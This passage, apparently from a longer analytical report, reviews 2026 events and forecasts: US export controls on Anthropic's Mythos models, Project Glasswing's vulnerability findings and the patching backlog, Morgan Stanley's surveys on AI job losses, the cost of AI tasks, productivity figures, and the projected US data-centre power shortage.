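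The legal basis was just as new, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

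The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. On 26 June Commerce let selected US critical infrastructure operators use the model again, and four days later it withdrew the controls entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who explained the decision by citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

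Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said there had been "no preparatory work" and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made a similar criticism in *What Should Be Done* (2026), arguing that the voluntary programme had become compulsory licensing in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which also says that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The 60-day deadline fell at about that time, so officials may have met it, but nobody outside can check what they decided.

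By the definition at the start of this section, the government was unprepared, because it could test models but had not agreed how to act on the results. Its best defence is that the danger was real and it acted quickly. Mayer Brown accepted that there was public evidence of a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Detailed rules would also have been difficult to write in 2025, because nobody knew which abilities would matter, but officials could have chosen a threshold and asked Congress for clear powers without knowing what the next model would do.

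### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April to help defenders find flaws in important software before attackers had a tool like Mythos Preview. It gave about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access to the tool and up to $100 million in usage credits. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

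The number of publicly recorded software flaws also rose. Software companies list known flaws in a shared catalogue, and each entry is called a CVE. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious CVEs from 21 large organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. The same organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. A later update, Epoch AI (2026), puts June at about 1,550 but describes it as more than three times the old record, so Epoch had probably revised the earlier months upwards as well.

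These counts are an imperfect measure of danger, partly because organisations differ in what they report. Linux, for example, began in 2024 to register thousands of fixes that it had previously not listed. A large company also usually publishes a flaw in its own product when the fix is ready, so a record month can mean that defenders are finding and fixing more flaws. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to check version 150 of its Firefox browser and patched 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as a comparable check with an earlier Claude model had found.

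The security firm VulnCheck noted that Mozilla had an advantage because it had been using advanced AI models to look for flaws since February. Other defenders could also have started before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reported a startup's claim that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate it. If so, what most defenders lacked before April was money and a sense of urgency, and Project Glasswing supplied both.

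There were too few people to check and repair the flaws the model found. Anthropic wrote in May that progress was now limited by how quickly flaws could be verified, reported and patched, rather than by how quickly they could be found. Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects with only a few maintainers, often volunteers. These maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches.

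Five months after the launch, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of roughly 26,000 findings. Fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer, and the ledger marked 202 (0.8%) as fixed. Maintainers had received another 2,096 that the ledger did not yet show as fixed.

The real situation is probably better than that. Many findings are unconfirmed and some will turn out to be mistakes, a maintainer may fix a flaw long before anyone updates the ledger, and partners' fixes to their own products may never appear there. But none of this explains why so few findings had reached a maintainer. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most details of unpatched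 flaws, because publishing them would help attackers, but it could still have published better totals.

The backlog matters more because Mythos Preview was best at turning known flaws into working attacks. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it yet is exposed. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

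### Whether the warning was itself preparation

One could conclude from the same events that the system worked. Anthropic recognised that its model was dangerous, told officials, kept it from the public and gave it first to people who could repair important software. Regulators warned the banks on the first day. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was close to Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, no catastrophe followed. On this view, a society doesn't need to have everything ready in advance, because it can prepare after a lab discovers a new ability and before everyone has it.

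This is a strong argument for staged release, which has made Firefox users safer, but the short delay weakens the argument. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Project Glasswing began, and the public got Fable 5 after nine weeks. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), a week before it released Fable 5. The safeguards on the public models gave defenders some extra time, but nobody could know how much, since Anthropic itself expected someone to get around them eventually.

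The delay also depended on Anthropic's choice, since no US law clearly required the company to hold the model back. A rival that reached the same ability first might have released its model at once. The lack of a catastrophe by the summer is encouraging, but it could mean that defenders were ready, that the safeguards held, or that few capable attackers had tried.

Little of this preparation can be credited to Morgan Stanley's warning. A bank's head of security who read it in March would have learned that AI was about to improve, but not that the first urgent problem would be flaws in the bank's own software.

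## Jobs, prices and electricity: the bank's other forecasts

Morgan Stanley also predicted that better AI models would put middle-income jobs at risk and push prices down, and that US data centres would run short of electricity through 2028. By December the electricity forecast looked the strongest of the three, although the bank had revised its numbers several times. US companies were employing fewer white-collar workers than expected from past trends, possibly in part because of AI. There was no sign yet that AI had lowered prices overall.

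### The survey behind the 4%

The bank's main evidence on jobs was a survey of 935 executives, described in Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026). Their companies had all used AI for at least a year and were in five sectors where the bank expected large effects soon: food and household goods retailing, property, transport, healthcare equipment and services, and cars. The executives said that over 12 months AI had led their companies to cut 11% of jobs, leave another 12% unfilled and make new hires equal to 18%. The bank reports a net loss of 4%, although the rounded figures give 5%.

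The bank's page lists the US, Germany, Japan and Australia, but the survey also covered the UK, which had the largest net job loss. It was 8%, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount*, compared with 7% in Japan and 4% in both Germany and Australia. US companies reported a net gain of 2%. A simple average of the five countries gives the bank's 4%. Weighting them by workforce would give a loss of about 2%, because the US has about half of their combined workers.

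Byrd said the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario" for jobs. Lichtenberg did not include that caution in the March article and called the 4% "directly attributable to AI adoption".

The bank's second survey covered banking, software, computer hardware, chips and professional services. These companies reported a net job loss of 5%, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock*. Software companies and banks had much more use for the AI of early 2026 than supermarkets and property managers, so the similar losses in the two surveys are odd. Companies in the second survey even reported a smaller productivity gain, 9.6% compared with 11.5% in the first. One explanation is that many executives were reporting a general impression of AI rather than something they had measured.

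### What executives can know

Executives know how many people their companies let go, but they have to guess how many of those jobs they would have cut without AI. Some have a reason to overstate AI's role, because shareholders would rather hear that a company cut jobs by using AI well than that it hired too many people in 2021. According to Pound Sterling Live, the bank noted that European stock markets had increasingly rewarded companies for lasting cuts in headcount. Other executives may play down AI's role to avoid bad publicity.

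The gross figures suggest that some respondents attributed ordinary turnover to AI. Taken literally, they mean that, because of AI, these companies eliminated or left unfilled almost a quarter of their jobs in a single year and created new ones equal to nearly a fifth of the total. Managers' optimism about AI is also an unreliable guide to results. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reported no measurable link between that optimism and productivity.

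A much larger survey found almost no effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the companies used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their company over the past three years. The executives who used AI regularly may not have used it for much, since average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

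The bank chose companies with more AI experience, but that can't fully explain the difference. Even if every company that noticed an effect in the larger survey used AI, about one AI-using company in seven would have noticed one. Those companies would have had to cut an average of 28% of their jobs for the average loss among all AI users to reach 4%. The choice of sectors and the wording of the questions probably explain much of the rest. The larger survey is the better guide to the economy as a whole.

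British employment statistics also fit small effects better than large ones. Official figures from April show that the number of UK payroll employees, about 30 million in total, fell by 74,000 over a year. If companies like those in the bank's first survey employed only one in ten British workers, an 8% loss would have removed about 240,000 jobs. Growth elsewhere could have hidden some of this loss, but the 8% figure does not apply to the whole British labour market.

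Executives expect larger effects later. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In October, 52% of finance chiefs in a UK survey by the accounting firm Deloitte expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). That figure is a share of companies, so it would be just as high if each company expecting cuts planned to cut only one job.

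### The missing white-collar jobs

The strongest sign of trouble in the US came from hiring. In November the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The two groups attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

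The pattern matches part of what the bank found. In both of its surveys, companies left more jobs unfilled than they eliminated, and the losses were heaviest among people early in their careers. A company that stops replacing junior staff avoids redundancy payments and bad publicity. Such cuts are also hard to see because companies don't announce the jobs they leave unfilled.

But the decline began too early for AI to explain all of it. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and models could not yet reliably do much office work on their own. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies were shrinking after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The estimate of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. AI may have prolonged a slump that started for other reasons, but it would be hard to tell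 whether the slump would have lasted as long without it.

The bank's economists ran a more useful test in November, when they compared industries. They found that employment had begun to fall in those most exposed to AI, according to 新浪网's *AI是引擎还是杀手* (2026), a Chinese account of their note. They thought AI was probably responsible for job losses in data processing and software, where companies were cutting staff faster while output grew strongly, and in lending, including commercial banks and mortgage businesses. They attributed losses in private education and company management to other causes, such as tighter federal regulation and a shrinking young population.

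Overall, the economists described the replacement of workers as "micro", not "macro", and as a distant, secondary reason for the rise in productivity. This is far milder than the impression the 4% figure gave in March. It is also more credible, because the economists examined output and employment instead of asking managers for the cause. They can still mistake a coincidence for an effect of AI, particularly in lending, which depends heavily on interest rates.

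The forecast about middle-income jobs is therefore unproven. The evidence fits a modest effect on a few occupations and on young people looking for their first office job. A 4% fall in one year across the whole economy would have been one of the worst on record, and nothing of that size happened.

### Byrd's $55

Morgan Stanley's arguments about jobs and prices both start from the idea that AI, in the words Lichtenberg quoted from the bank, "ostensibly 'replicates' the work done by humans at a severely reduced cost". The bank argues that competition then forces companies to pass the savings on through lower prices.

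On Morgan Stanley's podcast of 28 April, Byrd cited a study by one of the big AI labs, which had found that a typical business user could hand a model work that would take a person about an hour and a half, saving about $55. He put the price of AI at roughly $5 per million tokens and said a fairly complex task used tens of thousands. At 50,000 tokens, the model would cost 25 cents, so each dollar spent on AI would replace $220 of labour.

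By late July Byrd put the cost at $2 to $5 per task. *AI Compute Demand to Outstrip Supply; Market Bifurcation Risk* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI on the bank's research, gives $2 to $3. At $3.50, the midpoint of Byrd's range, each dollar replaces about $16 of labour, less than a tenth of what the April figures implied. The bank did not explain the change. The most likely reason is that companies had moved to agents, which use many more tokens. At the April price, $3.50 would buy 700,000 tokens.

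Even $16 for every dollar would be an excellent return, but the calculation leaves out several costs. Someone has to explain the task to the model and check the result, and some results will be unusable. Suppose checking takes half an hour and one attempt in five fails completely:

| | Per task |
|---|---|
| Labour saved if the model succeeds every time | $55.00 |
| Tokens | −$3.50 |
| Half an hour of checking, at the same wage | −$18.30 |
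| Redoing one task in five by hand | −$11.00 |
| Remaining saving | $22.20 |

(These checking and failure rates are made up. On the long tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, checking took experts more than a quarter of the time that the task itself did.)

The remaining $22 is still over six times the price of the tokens, so Byrd was right that many companies would gain from using more AI. But almost all the cost is now human time, so cheaper tokens would hardly reduce it. To reduce it much, the model would have to become more reliable, so that people could check its work less.

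Saving an hour of a salaried employee's time also doesn't by itself save the company $37, because it still pays the same salary. The company gains only if the employee does something else useful or if it eventually employs fewer people, so the jobs forecast and the price forecast depend on each other. The $55 figure also comes from a lab that sells tokens, and Byrd did not say how the lab had measured it.

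### From cheaper work to lower prices

Customers may not get all of the gap between $55 and $3.50, because the AI company can take some by charging more for tokens and the employer can keep some as profit. Byrd expected AI companies to charge more. In the same April conversation, he said compute was so scarce that its owners would have "a lot of pricing power". That would benefit hyperscalers but work against the forecast of falling prices, at least until the shortage ends.

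Current AI use is also too small to lower prices much. The median employee spends under $11 a month on tokens, which pays for no more than two to six tasks at $2 to $5 each. By Byrd's figures, those tasks would save at most about $300 of labour. That is about 5% of the roughly $5,900 a month that a full-time employee costs at the same hourly wage, and it is the most the company could pass on to customers. Programmers and other heavy users spend far more than the median, so the effect could be much larger in software.

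Deflation usually means a fall in the general level of prices, but much of what Byrd described was a change in relative prices. In Morgan Stanley's *AI's $3 Trillion Question* (2026), recorded at the March conference, he said that assets AI cannot make cheaper should become more valuable relative to everything else. His examples included metals, infrastructure, high-end property and the one principal resort on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. He excluded offices, presumably because fewer office workers need less space. Average prices could keep rising at 2% a year throughout, because a central bank can respond to cheaper software and legal work by lowering interest rates, which encourages spending on other things.

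Average prices kept rising in 2026. In April, Andrew Sheets, the bank's head of fixed income research, described US inflation as elevated, partly because the conflict with Iran had disrupted energy supplies. In July he said that core inflation was close to its average in 1997–98 and 2005–06, neither of which was deflationary. The Bank of England was also worried about inflation from energy. AI may have kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been, but nobody has shown this in the overall figures.

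### Productivity and Furman's change of tone

The evidence for faster productivity growth was better. In the second quarter of 2026, US output per worker was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to an account of the bank's November note by Sina (新浪网). That was down from 3.0% in the first quarter but double the average of the past 20 years. Twelve industries highly exposed to AI contributed 2.0 of the 2.4 percentage points, up from 1.4 points a year before.

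Higher productivity slows inflation by reducing the labour cost of each unit a company produces. If wages rise by 4% a year and output per worker by 1.2%, labour costs per unit rise by about 2.8%. If output per worker rises by 2.4% instead, labour costs per unit rise by about 1.6%. That improvement would be very valuable, but prices would still rise.

The bank's explanation of the figures also fits poorly with its argument about prices. Its economists had concluded earlier in the year that productivity was rising because companies were investing heavily in AI infrastructure, not because they had reorganised their work around AI, and the November note largely kept that conclusion. Buying more equipment can raise a worker's output without AI copying anyone's job, so most of the 2.0 points may have little to do with the mechanism Byrd described. The industries in this group may also have grown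 quickly for other reasons, so their high exposure to AI does not show how much of the growth AI caused.

In March Lichtenberg reported that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, now agreed that AI was showing up in the national productivity figures. By November Furman was calling the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Much of the investment was spent on imports, which do not add to US output.

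Furman may have changed his mind less than this suggests. The March account of his view is third-hand, because Lichtenberg was reporting the economist Alex Imas's description of it. Someone can also believe both that AI has raised productivity and that the effect is small. The November statement is in Furman's own words and draws on more data, so it deserves more weight. In it, he also agreed with the bank's economists that the economy had so far gained mainly from building AI infrastructure.

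### How the bank calculated the power gap

The electricity forecast is the most detailed of the three. In Morgan Stanley's model, analysts start with the number of AI chips they expect manufacturers to sell, calculate how much power those chips will use, and then estimate how many of the chips will go to the US.

On Morgan Stanley's 5 March podcast, Byrd said the US would need about 74 GW of data centres through 2028. Developers had recently built or were building about 10 GW, and the grid could supply another 15. That left

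74 − 10 − 15 = 49 GW,

the same shortfall that the bank had published a week earlier in Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026).

Developers would have to fill this gap without waiting for a normal grid connection. Byrd thought that they could get 10 to 15 GW by converting sites that had been mining Bitcoin, which already have large power supplies. Gas turbines would provide a lot more, with help from fuel cells, renewable energy and a few nuclear plants. He put these sources at over 40 GW in total but did not expect all the projects to succeed. The March note's final gap was 9 to 18 GW, which implies that between 31 and 40 GW would arrive in time. (On stage Byrd gave the gap as 10% to 20% of the total, or about 7 to 15 GW, so the two ranges differ slightly.)

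The estimate depends heavily on the unconventional sources, because the gap is a small difference between large numbers. If a quarter of the planned 40 GW did not become available, the gap would more than double, from 9 GW to 19 GW. Each source also has its own bottleneck. Byrd said that the US needed hundreds of thousands more electricians, so the power forecast also implies more jobs in that trade.

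### What "15-15-15" means

Because power was scarce, sites that already had it became very valuable. According to Lichtenberg, the bank's shorthand for the resulting deals was "15-15-15", for a 15-year lease, a 15% yield and $15 of value created per watt. In a typical deal, a former Bitcoin miner builds a data centre on its site and leases it to a hyperscaler, which installs its own chips.

The yield is presumably the yearly income from the lease divided by the cost of construction. Suppose, for illustration, that the building costs $12 per watt and the owner earns $1.80 per watt each year, a 15% yield. If investors will pay 15 times that income for the property, it is worth $27 per watt, and the owner has created $15 of value per watt.

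The third number is the least certain, because it depends on what the building will be worth when the lease ends. If the income stopped after 15 years and investors wanted a 7% return, the lease would be worth about $16 per watt today, and the owner would have created only about $4 per watt in value. A site with a good power connection will probably still be worth something in 15 years, but it may be worth less if electricity is no longer scarce.

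Real deals had similar terms. In April the developer Applied Digital signed a 15-year lease with a hyperscaler for 300 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model*. At $15 per watt, a lease of that size would create $4.5 billion of value. Byrd said such deals had created $10 to $18 of value per watt for Bitcoin companies whose sites the stock market had previously valued at $1 to $2 per watt. Hyperscalers were also paying more over time, which is good evidence that they took the shortage seriously, because they would have little reason to pay so much for power they could easily get elsewhere.

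### A growing gap

The bank's estimates changed considerably over a year. The table's first row comes from *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025), an Investing.com article. The July figures come from Byrd's podcast, and the October figures from EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028*.

| Date of estimate | Power needed through 2028 | Gap before unconventional sources | Gap after them |
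|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | not reported | 44 GW | about 13 GW |
| March 2026 | 74 GW | 49 GW | 9 to 18 GW |
| July 2026 | 68 GW | 38 GW | not reported |
| October 2026 | about 94 GW | not reported | 32 GW |

(The 94 GW follows from the bank's statement that 32 GW was about 34% of the need.)

The bank's estimate of electricity supply barely changed between March and October, although news reports tended to present the October figure as a worsening shortage. In March it expected between 56 and 65 GW of the need to be met, and in October about 62 GW. Expected demand grew by about 20 GW, which accounts for essentially all of the increase in the gap. The comparison is approximate, since the estimates may not all start counting in the same year, but it suggests that the gap widened because the bank became more optimistic about AI.

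The October model relied mostly on gas. It included about 19 GW from turbines and engines at the data centres and about 6 GW from fuel cells, according to 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*, an article on Wallstreetcn. The article also cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the US will need more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030. That is fewer than the hundreds of thousands of electricians Byrd mentioned in March.

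According to 金融界's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026), the bank expected 160 GW of new demand from 2026 to 2029 and a gap of 77 GW after counting existing grid capacity and generating equipment that developers had already bought. EconoTimes gave the gap as about 72 GW. Together with the October estimate for 2028, the 160 GW total implies that demand would grow by 66 GW in 2029 alone, more than twice the yearly average for the previous three years.

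The shortage could also hurt the investments the bank had recommended in March. A hyperscaler that can't power its new chips may delay or cancel its next order. The bank thought makers of memory, optical parts and power-management chips were most at risk, and that Nvidia was safer because its chips do more work per unit of electricity.

### Five gigawatts and 41 ballots

The 32 GW shortage will show up as data centre projects that open late, shrink, move abroad or never start, rather than as a gap anyone can observe directly. Some of this had begun by November. 李 reported that Oracle's 1.3 GW Project Lighthouse in Wisconsin might not get full power until October 2028 or even spring 2029. The bank had also lowered its forecast of the US share of the world's computing power from 60% to 55%.

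In November the bank estimated that about 5 GW of US capacity planned for 2028 would open in 2029 instead, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*. The 32 GW figure is different because it is the gap between the electricity developers need and what they can get, not an estimate of late construction. The delayed capacity is about 5% of the need through 2028, so the bank was still describing a boom with some late projects, and it expected the large cloud companies to broadly keep their spending plans.

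The bank linked the latest fall in AI shares to worries about the November elections. On 3 November, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

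In February Byrd expected electricity bills to draw more national attention before the midterms, and he said that utilities needed to protect their customers from the cost of new data centres. His colleague Ariana Salvatore reported in July that developers had cancelled or delayed about $156 billion of projects in 2025 and almost as much in the first quarter of 2026. By August local governments had passed more than 300 moratoria since 2023, according to Morgan Stanley's *Thoughts on the Market*.

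Local opposition may not reduce total construction. A developer that loses a vote in one town can try another, and Salvatore thought some hyperscalers might start projects earlier to get ahead of tighter rules. But moving takes time, and the US has a limited number of places with spare power, land and willing neighbours. The ballots therefore make the bank's forecast shortage through 2028 more likely, though for political reasons that its March calculation did not include.

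Some evidence supports voters who blame data centres for their electricity bills. A working paper covering 2010 to 2024 estimated that new data centres had raised US household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes. That is a small effect over 14 years, but most of the AI construction came later. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. Regulators will partly determine how much of the cost households pay. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose new ones, including protections for other customers. Five of the answers are due on 16 November and the sixth on 20 November.
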